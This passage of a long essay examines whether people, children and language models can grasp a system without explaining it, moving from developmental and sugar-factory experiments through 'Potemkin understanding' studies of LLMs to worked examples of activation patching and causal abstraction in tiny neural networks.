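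In this case, the toddlers heard an explanation before they grasped how the plane worked. They probably couldn't have explained it themselves, but they could use an adult's explanation better than Pritchard's boy could use what the fire chief told him about the wiring. But they had also watched the block and the plane several times, while the boy had seen only a burned house.

### Hands and words

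In 1974, Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children between about four and nine to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks were ordinary, and some had a weight at one end, sometimes hidden inside. The youngest children usually succeeded by moving a block back and forth and feeling which way it tipped. Children of about six or seven often did worse. They tried to balance every block at its middle, and when a weighted block fell off, they tried the middle again or said it wouldn't balance. The oldest children allowed for the weight and succeeded.

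Imagine a wooden block 20 centimetres long that weighs 100 grams, with another 100 grams of lead at its right-hand end. The wood acts as if all its weight were 10 centimetres from the left end, and the lead is at 20 centimetres, so the block balances at 15. The six-year-olds would expect it to balance at 10, the middle, because most blocks they have handled balance there. They treat the balancing point as depending on the length of the block but not on where the weight is.

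The four-year-old may not grasp anything that the six-year-old has forgotten, because she may have had no expectation about the weighted block before she felt it tip. She finds the balance point by trial and error, much as a researcher can find out what a neural network will do by running it. The six-year-old does make a prediction, though it is wrong, and her failures could eventually teach her about weight.

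Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that results like theirs could help explain why infants seem to know so much about objects when they only have to look, while much older children fail when they have to act. That explanation fits the toddlers who didn't try the block, but it doesn't fit the six-year-olds very well, because they act confidently on a mistaken idea.

Children's gestures can also show that they have noticed something they don't mention. In 1986, Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow studied how children between five and eight explained their answers to problems such as whether pouring water from a tall glass into a wide dish changes the amount. A child might say that there was less water in the dish because the water level was lower, while her hands showed how wide the dish was. Children whose gestures often differed from their words were more likely to benefit from a lesson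 on the problem.

The child who shows the dish's width with her hands has noticed something relevant, but she still gives the wrong answer. She may not see that the water is lower *because* the dish is wider, so she probably understands part of the system without grasping the dependence that matters. She may also resemble Khalifa's Fred, who explains the oscillator in sign language, because she can't yet put the width into words but expresses it in a gesture that adults can read.

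### The sugar factory

Adults can also become good at something without being able to explain it. In 1984, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to run a simulated sugar factory on a computer. In each round they chose how many workers to employ, and the computer told them how much sugar the factory had produced. They had to bring production to a target and keep it there. Nobody told them the rule, which was

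output = 2 × workforce − previous output + noise.

The workforce is in hundreds of people and the output in thousands of tons. Both go from 1 to 12, and the noise is −1, 0 or 1.

Suppose the last output was 6 and the target is 9. It seems natural to hire 9. Ignoring the noise, this gives 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, which is too much. If you then keep the workforce at 9 to see whether output settles, you get 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, and after that 12 again. If you instead cut the workforce to 7 after the first 12, you get 2 × 7 − 12 = 2.

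The answer is to hire a number of workers halfway between the last output and the target. If the last output was 6 and the target is 9, that number is 7.5, which we can round up to 8. The next output is then 2 × 8 − 6 = 10. Halfway is now 9.5, which we could round down to 9, giving 2 × 9 − 10 = 8. Berry and Broadbent counted any output within one of the target as a success because of the noise, so both rounds would count.

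In Berry and Broadbent's experiments, practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Instruction about how to reach the target improved their answers, but it improved their control of the factory only if they also had to give reasons aloud for their choices as they made them. The results seemed to show that people could learn how a system worked without being able to put that knowledge into words, and that they could also learn to describe the system without getting better at controlling it.

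But someone can do well at this task while knowing very little about the factory. After an output of 8, 9 or 10, hiring 9 gives 10, 9 or 8, all of which count as successes. A person who gets close to the target and keeps hiring 9 can therefore go on succeeding for a while without noticing that the previous output matters. She will also see a narrower range of outputs than someone who keeps missing the target. If we ask her about an output of 3, she may do badly because she has rarely seen one, and not because her knowledge is in a form she can't put into words.

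In 1995, Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey made the more general objection that people had memorised particular situations and what had worked in them, for example that hiring 8 had succeeded when the last output was 6. In their experiments, people did better in situations they had already handled correctly, but showed little sign of carrying this skill over to new ones. If that is right, people learned a list of answers through practice and had no rule to put into words.

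### A rule or a list of answers?

For a target of 9, a complete list needs only 12 lines, one for each possible previous output. We could test whether someone is relying on such a list by changing the target to 4. If the last output was 6, someone following the list would still hire 8, which gives 10. Someone who grasps how output depends on both the workforce and the previous output can work out that she should hire 5, since 2 × 5 − 6 = 4.

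A person might have memorised the result of all 144 combinations of workforce and previous output. She could reach any target without grasping the rule, so to test her grasp of it we would have to change the factory. Suppose new machines make each worker 50% more productive, so the rule now multiplies the workforce by 3 instead of 2. Every result she memorised is now wrong, but someone who grasps the rule can change the multiplier. If the last output was 6 and the target is 9, she should choose a workforce of 5, because 3 × 5 − 6 = 9. We could make the test fairer to people who are bad at arithmetic by asking only whether she now needs more workers or fewer.

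Dienes and Fahey's results suggest that most of the factory managers would fail even the easier test. The youngest block balancers might do well with a new block, but only after feeling it tip, so we couldn't tell whether they had anticipated anything. The children in Church and Goldin-Meadow's study weren't making predictions about new situations, so their gestures can't settle the question.

The children who stopped the music pass a test like this. They had no memory of anyone taking a block off to stop it, so they had to combine what they had learned about A with what they already knew about machines. Choosing a picture of the gear toy is weaker evidence, because the children had already seen everything they needed to match. Predicting what each gear would do alone is a better test, and about half the children passed it for any one arrangement. But nobody has shown that these children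 couldn't explain their answers. A four-year-old who takes off A might easily be able to say that A makes it go.

The toddlers who saw the plane attached directly to the base were less than two years old on average, and could hardly have stated an explanation. They hadn't seen a person move the block or heard anyone say that the block made the plane go. But 11 of the 16 looked at the plane after moving the block themselves. The researchers had made the base longer so that they could tell a look at the plane from a look at the block. Bonawitz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 14-month-olds saw a cloth move by itself and carry a toy away, and then pushed the cloth themselves to move the toy.

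Goddu and Gopnik date the ability to reason about causes that don't involve anyone's actions to around the age of four. These toddlers seem to manage it earlier when one object touches another, but only with one cause and one effect. They might well have failed if the experimenters had put the wire back.

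## Can someone state a correct explanation without grasping it, and what does explaining add?

The toddlers who looked up at the plane seem to have grasped a dependency they couldn't have stated. The boy whose house burned down, by contrast, can repeat what the fire chief said about the wiring but can do very little else with it.

If the toddlers do grasp how the plane works, then articulation isn't a necessary part of understanding. It could still be evidence of understanding, or a cause of it if people grasp more of a thing by trying to explain it. These claims are easy to mix up. If students learn more when they explain a textbook to themselves, it doesn't follow that a student who can't explain it has learned nothing.

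### Zips and bicycles

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, people first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items. Then they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, with each step causing the next. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

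People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence. If you think you know the capital of Hungary, you can check by trying to name it. It's easier to overestimate how well you understand a zip because its teeth and slider are visible, and Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake seeing the parts for understanding how they work.

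This is awkward for Zagzebski, who put so much trust in apparent understanding. People felt they understood, then noticed a gap when they tried to write the explanation down. But we might see the same drop if people grasped how zips work, couldn't find the words, and wrongly concluded that they had never understood them. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested whether people's explanations make their knowledge look shallower than it is. The explanations stayed shallow even after people got help, which counts against this possibility but doesn't rule it out.

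Part of the drop in ratings may have causes other than discovering a gap. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, ratings also fall when the question simply makes clear that it is about the mechanism. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not to hear about radio waves. So people who rate their understanding of zips highly may be rating how well they can use one. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) reports that ratings also fall after people explain something unrelated. Trying to explain a zip can't show you a gap in your account of the tides, but it might make you more modest in general.

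In 2006, Rebecca Lawson avoided these problems by testing what people knew about bicycles. She gave them a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to draw the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. She then asked them to pick the correct position of each part from four pictures. Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously affect how the bicycle worked. Some people drew a frame that joined the two wheels, which would make steering impossible. Others drew the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned.

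| Who took part | Number | At least one mistake in the drawing | At least one wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in front of them | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

Nearly all of these people had learned to ride. Telling them to think about what the chain does and how you steer didn't help. (Lawson attributes the higher error rate in that group mainly to its larger proportion of women, who made more mistakes than men.)

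Choosing a picture takes no words or drawing skill, so most of these people can't have had a good grasp of bicycles that they just couldn't express. Even if they had forgotten what a bicycle looks like, a grasp of how steering works would have let them rule out a chain around both wheels, by asking what would happen to it when the handlebars turned.

They did grasp something, since they presumably knew that pedalling harder makes a bicycle go faster and that it won't go anywhere if the chain comes off. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, says that people have "skeletal frameworks" of expectations, which they fill in when they need to. This is a small and rather vague dependency map, but it's enough for everyday cycling.

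Lawson could see the gap from the drawings more clearly than the people who made them. On a seven-point scale, the average rating in the first group fell only from 4.6 to 4.5, and in the second from 4.2 to 4.0. Neither drop was statistically significant. You notice when you get stuck halfway through explaining a zip, but if you confidently draw a chain around both wheels, you have no reason to notice the mistake unless you imagine riding the bike around a corner. Trying to explain something is therefore a good way to find gaps in your understanding, but a worse way to find mistaken beliefs about what depends on what.

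### Definitions that don't help

Most of Lawson's non-experts couldn't have given a good explanation, so their case doesn't show whether someone who can give one understands the system. We usually assume that a person who can does understand. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) questions whether we can safely assume the same of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can explain almost anything fluently.

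Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested this by comparing what models said about a concept with how they used it. They note that an exam can test understanding with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can get entirely right only if her interpretation is *f*\*. Potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages, is getting every question in a keystone right while *f* ≠ *f*\*.

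Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the lines should have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and others think that any three-line poem will do. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone for people, because only someone who understands haiku will reject it. But a language model might have learned to reject any poem that mentions the moon. If our 5-8-5 poem mentioned the moon, the model would pass, and we would wrongly expect it to judge other poems correctly.

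Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2%) correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to say whether something was an example of the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to make a poem rhyme that way, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

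The paper reports a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. For the first task, the paper doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1. The models therefore gave the wrong answer about 27.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two figures are simple failure rates. For writing examples, the failure rate ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL.

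Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it separately whether what it had produced was an example. Across the nine models in this test, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini. Someone who sincerely believed that haiku follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would still recognise her own poems as haiku, so they conclude that the models' failures come partly from having no single, stable idea of a concept.

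### Would people do any better?

Nobody measured how often people who can define these concepts misapply them. Mancoridis and colleagues say the tasks aren't too hard for people, and support this with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. This is convincing for rhymes but less so for deciding whether somebody on Reddit is committing the sunk cost fallacy, where a person could easily define the fallacy and still get a few cases wrong.

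People can also fail to use explanations that they certainly understand. Lawson, who scuba dives, describes offering to fetch three weight belts from a nearby boat. She put on her own belt, took another in each hand, slipped into the water and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She had carried lead belts for years and could have told anybody what they were for. It would be odd to say that she didn't understand them, since she could explain what had gone wrong after she dropped two of the belts and reached the ladder.

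Giving a definition isn't a very good test of understanding for people either, since students can memorize one. Mancoridis and colleagues recognize this problem and simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly to pass. This only modestly increased how often passing models answered ten further questions correctly. But if a model had to get all ten right, the standard was high, because someone who is right 90% of the time will get ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

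A definition of a rhyme scheme also specifies what counts as one, whereas an explanation gives the reason something is so. The experiment therefore shows that models could state a rule without reliably following it, which is close to, but not the same as, stating an explanation without grasping it. *TempoBench* (2025) comes closer. It requires models to trace how a system runs and then identify the conditions that a particular outcome depended on. The leading models traced at least 75% of the steps correctly but were much worse at finding the causes. When models without extended reasoning got the causes wrong, they had named too many conditions over 94% of the time. Extended reasoning reduced that share to between 75% and 84%.

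### Newer models

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 for definitions, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the strongest models of 2026. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that academic papers often understate what models can do, partly because models that fail a bare question may succeed with better prompting or tools. The tests can also be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions and grading mistakes. The leading models did very well once these flaws were taken into account. A model can't solve hard physics problems just by reciting definitions, so it would be wrong to assume that the 2025 rates describe today's best systems.

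There is still a gap between stating something and using it, though. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three fairly small models on short stories in which a character doesn't know something. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed tub of mouldy crisps. A model may have to say whether she knows about the mould, and then whether she will pay for the crisps or complain. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what characters knew, but only 28.9% of the questions about what they would do, where guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%.

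Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised the second score to 63.2%. As with Lawson in the harbour, at least some of what the model needed was available but unused. Saxena and colleagues caution that such a recovery doesn't prove the model had all the knowledge from the start.

The questions in *KLEAR* (2026), a set of tests in Korean, require the same knowledge but make it progressively harder to apply. When the testers supplied that knowledge, eight models still got between 62.7% and 94.3% of the hardest questions right. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised their scores by 2.9 to 15.3 points. The weaker models are in much the same position as the boy with the fire chief, but the best one made too few errors to fail this way often.

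In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) again tested whether models agree with themselves, using ten models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept. They averaged only 0.40 when they rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct and then tried to answer it. A low score on the second task could also mean that a model rewrote the question badly and then answered it well. A model can also be consistent but wrong, for example if it always treats a haiku as having 5-8-5 syllables. On a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes.

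The opposite failure sometimes occurs. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a definition that lacked an essential part, even though it supplied that part in its own reasoning. It evidently had the information but didn't detect the omission. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) suggests that neural networks often have a "fractured understanding", made of pieces that each work in a limited area. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment, but the description seems to fit them.

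Explaining something is evidence of understanding it, but the strength of that evidence depends on where the explanation came from. A plumber who explains in her own words why frozen pipes burst probably learned why from handling pipes. A language model has been trained on thousands of such explanations, so we learn more about whether it understands by asking what would happen if the water were salty than by asking it for another explanation.

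### Learning by explaining

In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. Students who explained the examples to themselves more went on to solve more problems. Psychologists call this the *self-explanation effect*, although this study alone did not establish that explaining helped, since good students might just be more inclined to explain things.

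In 1994, Chi and different colleagues tested whether explaining was the cause. They asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain each line of a text about blood circulation after reading it. Ten others read the text twice, which made up for some of the extra time that explaining took. The students who explained improved more. The experiment was small, but many others followed. In 2018, Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons from 64 reports and found an average advantage of 0.55 standard deviations for students whose teachers or materials prompted them to explain. If test scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the explaining group would score higher than about 71% of the other group.

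Cristine Legare and Tania Lombrozo (2014) tested whether an advantage like this might come from paying more attention to everything. They showed children aged three to six a toy made of coloured gears, and asked some to explain it and others only to observe it. The children who explained learned more about how the parts worked together and were better at rebuilding the toy. They were no better at remembering details that didn't affect how it worked, such as colours, and explaining could even make the younger children worse at this.

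That makes more sense if explaining leads children to look for what depends on what, and is hard to account for if explaining simply makes them concentrate. In Grimm's map of the coffee shop, no arrow runs from the colour of the cup to the spill, because the spill doesn't depend on the colour. A child working out why the propeller turns can ignore the colour of the gears for the same reason.

In a second experiment, Legare and Lombrozo gave children a more open prompt and compared those who explained with those who said something else. Again, the explainers learned more about how the toy worked, and they were better at making a new toy that did the same thing. So talking about the toy wasn't enough. But the children chose how to respond, and those who explained may have understood more to begin with.

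Explaining can also hinder learning. In 2013, Joseph Jay Williams and colleagues found that people who tried to explain what they were learning made more mistakes when the material contained no reliable pattern. They looked for a rule and tended to apply one even where it didn't fit.

All of this, along with the benefit of giving reasons aloud in the sugar factory, supports the claim that explaining causes understanding. It doesn't show that putting an explanation into words is part of understanding, because an activity can produce understanding without being part of it. It's also unclear how much speaking aloud contributes. Chi's students had to explain aloud so that the researchers could hear them, but they might have learned just as much by working out the same explanations silently. To find out, we would need to compare students who explain aloud with students who explain silently, but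 it would be hard to check that the silent students were explaining anything.

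## What would it take to grasp the dependencies inside a neural network?

We can't look inside a silent student's head to check whether she is explaining anything, but researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network. To see how much this helps, we can work through a tiny network by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are each 0 or 1, two units in the middle, and an output y:

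h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

("Max" picks the larger of two numbers, so a negative sum becomes zero.) Only four inputs are possible:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Anyone who knows this rule can predict all four outputs without knowing that the network has any units.

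Suppose we run the network on (1, 1) and record the value of h2, which is 1. We then run it on (1, 0), but replace h2's normal value of 0 with the recorded 1. Since h1 is still 1, the output is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. This is *activation patching*, replacing an activation with one recorded on another input and observing how the output changes. It is an intervention, like pushing the barometer's needle, because h2 no longer gets its value from the inputs.

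Someone who knows only the rule can't predict the −1. The rule doesn't mention h2, and a different network could follow the same rule but react differently to the patch. Suppose a network has units g1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and g2 = max(0, x2 − x1), and its output is g1 + g2. This "difference network" also outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. But if we patch g2 from (1, 1) into (1, 0), the output stays at 1, because g2 is 0 for both inputs. We could never tell the two networks apart from their inputs and outputs alone, just as the table of storms would have looked the same if the needle had caused the weather.

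### Matching a network to an algorithm

With two units, we can do the arithmetic ourselves. Nobody can do that in their head for billions of units, so researchers look for a simpler algorithm that matches what happens inside the network. For our original network, a good guess is an algorithm that checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answers yes if at least one is but not both.

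To test this guess, we have to say which part of the network goes with which part of the algorithm. Let h1 stand for "at least one", h2 for "both", and y for the answer, and read each of them as a yes if it is above zero. By patching one or both units, we can produce six combinations:

| h1 | h2 | y | At least one? | Both? | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
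| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | No | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

In all six rows, including the three that occur only when somebody patches the network, y is above zero exactly when the algorithm outputs yes. The algorithm is therefore a *causal abstraction* of the network, which means that corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

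An algorithm can get every answer right and still fail this test. For example, an algorithm could check whether only x1 is 1, check whether only x2 is 1, and answer yes if either check succeeds. This algorithm matches the difference network perfectly. But it can't match our original network, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so the hidden values don't show which input was 1.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition. Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. An *alignment* gives each variable in H its own group of variables in L, with no overlaps, and may leave some variables in L unused. It also has a function for each variable in H that turns the values of its group into a value of that variable. Together, these functions make up a translation τ from states of L to states of H. They also determine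 a translation ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. Then H is a "constructive abstraction" of L if, for every intervention *i* that ω can translate,

τ(Solve(L*ᵢ*)) = Solve(H*_ω(i)_*)

L with the subscript *i* is the network after the intervention, and "Solve" gives the values that all its variables then take. The equation means that we get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the resulting values, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. For example, if we set the inputs to (1, 0) and h2 to 1, the network gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and y = −1, which we translate as yes, yes and no. If we instead give the algorithm (1, 0) and set "both" to yes, we also get yes, yes and no.

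Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of patches after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. In our example it is 100%.

The algorithm predicts that the answer will change from yes to no, but not that the patched output will be −1. Leaving out detail can be an advantage. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, the algorithm treats h1 = 1 and h1 = 2 as the same, so it predicts that changing one to the other won't change the answer.

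### The Donkey Kong transistor

Brains are much harder to experiment on than networks, and neuroscientists often say they need more data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether more data would help. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A simulation let them record and change all 3,510 of its transistors, the tiny switches that make up the chip.

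In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Even if removing a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, that would not show that the transistor was specific to that game.

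Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". The transistor does something very simple that Donkey Kong happens to need when it starts, such as helping to add two binary digits. But it is true that the game wouldn't start without that transistor. In their experiment, Jonas and Kording answered 10,530 what-if questions (3,510 transistors times three games), presumably all correctly.

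Someone who memorized all 10,530 answers wouldn't know whether a fourth game would start without a given transistor, or what would happen if we removed any of the roughly 6.2 million pairs of transistors. She is like the person who memorized every result from the sugar factory and didn't know what to do when the machines changed.

Other methods also found real patterns that were hard to interpret. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct connection with it. They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict later activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which stores results. But while the chip was running Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's effect on the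 registers.

An engineering student knows something different about the chip. She knows that it reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (perhaps by adding the numbers in two registers), stores the result and goes on to the next instruction. She knows how the output of the module that handles each step depends on its input, though she may not know what a particular transistor does. If the part that adds numbers broke, she could predict trouble for any program that needed addition, including programs nobody has written yet.

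The study shows that someone can collect many true dependencies without finding the few that would let her work out the rest. It doesn't show that interventions are useless. Checking whether a game starts is a crude measure, and Jonas and Kording think they could have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. Patching is also more delicate than removal, since it changes a value and leaves the part in place.

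The simulation contained an accurate and complete map of the transistors. On Dellsén's definition, a person who grasped that whole map would understand the chip extremely well, but nobody can simulate 3,510 transistors in her head. Neural networks present the same problem. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, say that a complete mathematical description of a language model would, by itself, be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. A person needs a smaller map that she can use, and patching is supposed to show whether that map is right.

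### Too many algorithms

Patching could do this easily if only one algorithm ever passed the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two middle layers of three units each to follow the same rule as ours, outputting 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then looked for other algorithms that passed.

They first chose two algorithms and searched the network for groups of units that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, and could interpret the units of each one as logical steps in about 536 ways on average. That gives more than 45,000 accounts of one very small network, and most of them conflict.

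None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers increased the number of units in each layer from two to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

We can see how this happens by splitting h2 in our original network into two identical units, h2 and h3, each with half the effect:

y = h1 − h2 − h3

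This split network still follows the rule. We can test whether h2 now stands for "both inputs are 1" by patching it. If we patch h2 from (1, 1) into (1, 0), the output is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, and the algorithm also outputs no. If we patch h2 from (1, 0) into (1, 1), the output is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, and the algorithm also outputs yes. As long as we patch only h1 or h2, one at a time, every result fits the idea that h2 stands for "both". But h3 is identical to h2, so if we patch only h1 or h3, one at a time, every result fits the idea that h3 stands for "both".

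We can rule out both ideas with a few more patches. If h2 alone stands for "both", patching h3 should make no difference, but copying h3 from (1, 1) into (1, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0. On the same assumption, copying h1 and h2 together should make the two checks succeed and the answer no, but the output is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, which is a yes. If we copy h3 as well, the output is 0, as it should be. The same tests with h2 and h3 swapped rule out h3 alone, so "both" corresponds to h2 and h3 together.

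Preferring the simplest account would have led us to the wrong answer here, a single unit. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can solve the problem. They ask why we should reject a completely different account just because it has one more unit than its rival.

More targeted interventions are more promising. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends them for overdetermination, in which several parts of a network are each enough to produce a behaviour, much as the punch and the fix were each enough for Able to win. Training may also help. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several rules at once, the number of accounts fell, though there was no noticeable further drop after four rules. Many accounts can easily fit a rule with only four possible inputs, but the problem extends beyond networks with two binary inputs. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits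 in the last layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

It's less obvious that having many accounts is a problem. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps us predict and control the system. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a network gave the same answer to every what-if question, Grimm's test would give us no reason to prefer either. But two accounts can each pass the tests people have given them and still predict different results for other patches. In the split network, patching h2 from (1, 1) into (1, 0) should change the answer if h2 alone stands for "both", but not if h3 alone does.

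### Comparing networks without interpreting them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without first saying what that interpretation is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if any network that fits one also fits the other.

To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether each variant's activations are more like those of its original or those of the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, each should be the closer match about half the time. The score is 1 in that case and 0 if every variant is closer to its own original.

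They tested the method on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks from each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01.

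They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task where the model must finish a sentence with the right name. In "Ana and Tom went out, and Tom gave a coat to", for example, the next word should be "Ana". Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

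If a large model works like a small one, researchers could study the small one instead. They would still have to figure out how the small one works, because showing that two models share a mechanism doesn't explain the mechanism. Sun and Toneva also needed to know which parts of each language model were unimportant before they could make the variants, so their method depends on some of the circuit research it might otherwise replace.

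### When the key does the work

Like Dellsén's dependency models, ours have a key as well as a map. So far, our keys have been simple, such as "h2 stands for 'both'". Larger networks often need more complicated keys because a variable can be spread over many units.

Suppose we add a layer to our original network that mixes its two units:

u = h1 + h2

v = h1 − h2

y = 1.5 × v − 0.5 × u

The outputs are the same as before, but (u − v)/2, which equals h2, now stands for "both", and neither u nor v does alone. We can still patch this combination. On (1, 0), u and v are both 1, so (u + v)/2, which stands for "at least one", is 1, and (u − v)/2 is 0. If we change (u − v)/2 to 1, keep (u + v)/2 at 1, and mix them again, we get u = 2 and v = 0, so y = −1, as before.

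This key is *linear*, meaning it only multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds up the results. Most researchers who use causal abstraction have relied on linear keys, but the definition doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the key can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task.

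Two of the assumptions are especially important. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must have some activations that would lead to each possible output. Roughly, a complicated enough key can then itself identify the network's input from its activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and select activations that produce that output.

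This result doesn't apply to our original network because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations in h1 and h2, so even the most complicated key couldn't find "only x1 is 1" there. This exception probably doesn't cover large language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that before training, in the usual design for language models, different inputs almost certainly produce different activations if we ignore rounding.

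They then checked whether a computer could find such keys in practice. They used the same kind of sentence about Ana and Tom, and an algorithm that checks the order of the names and picks the right one. With a non-linear key, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights, which hadn't learned anything. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task.

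Linear keys gave more sensible results. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the match with a linear key improved roughly as the model learned the task, and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which we could miss if we allowed only linear keys. They say they have no principled way to decide how complicated a key should be.

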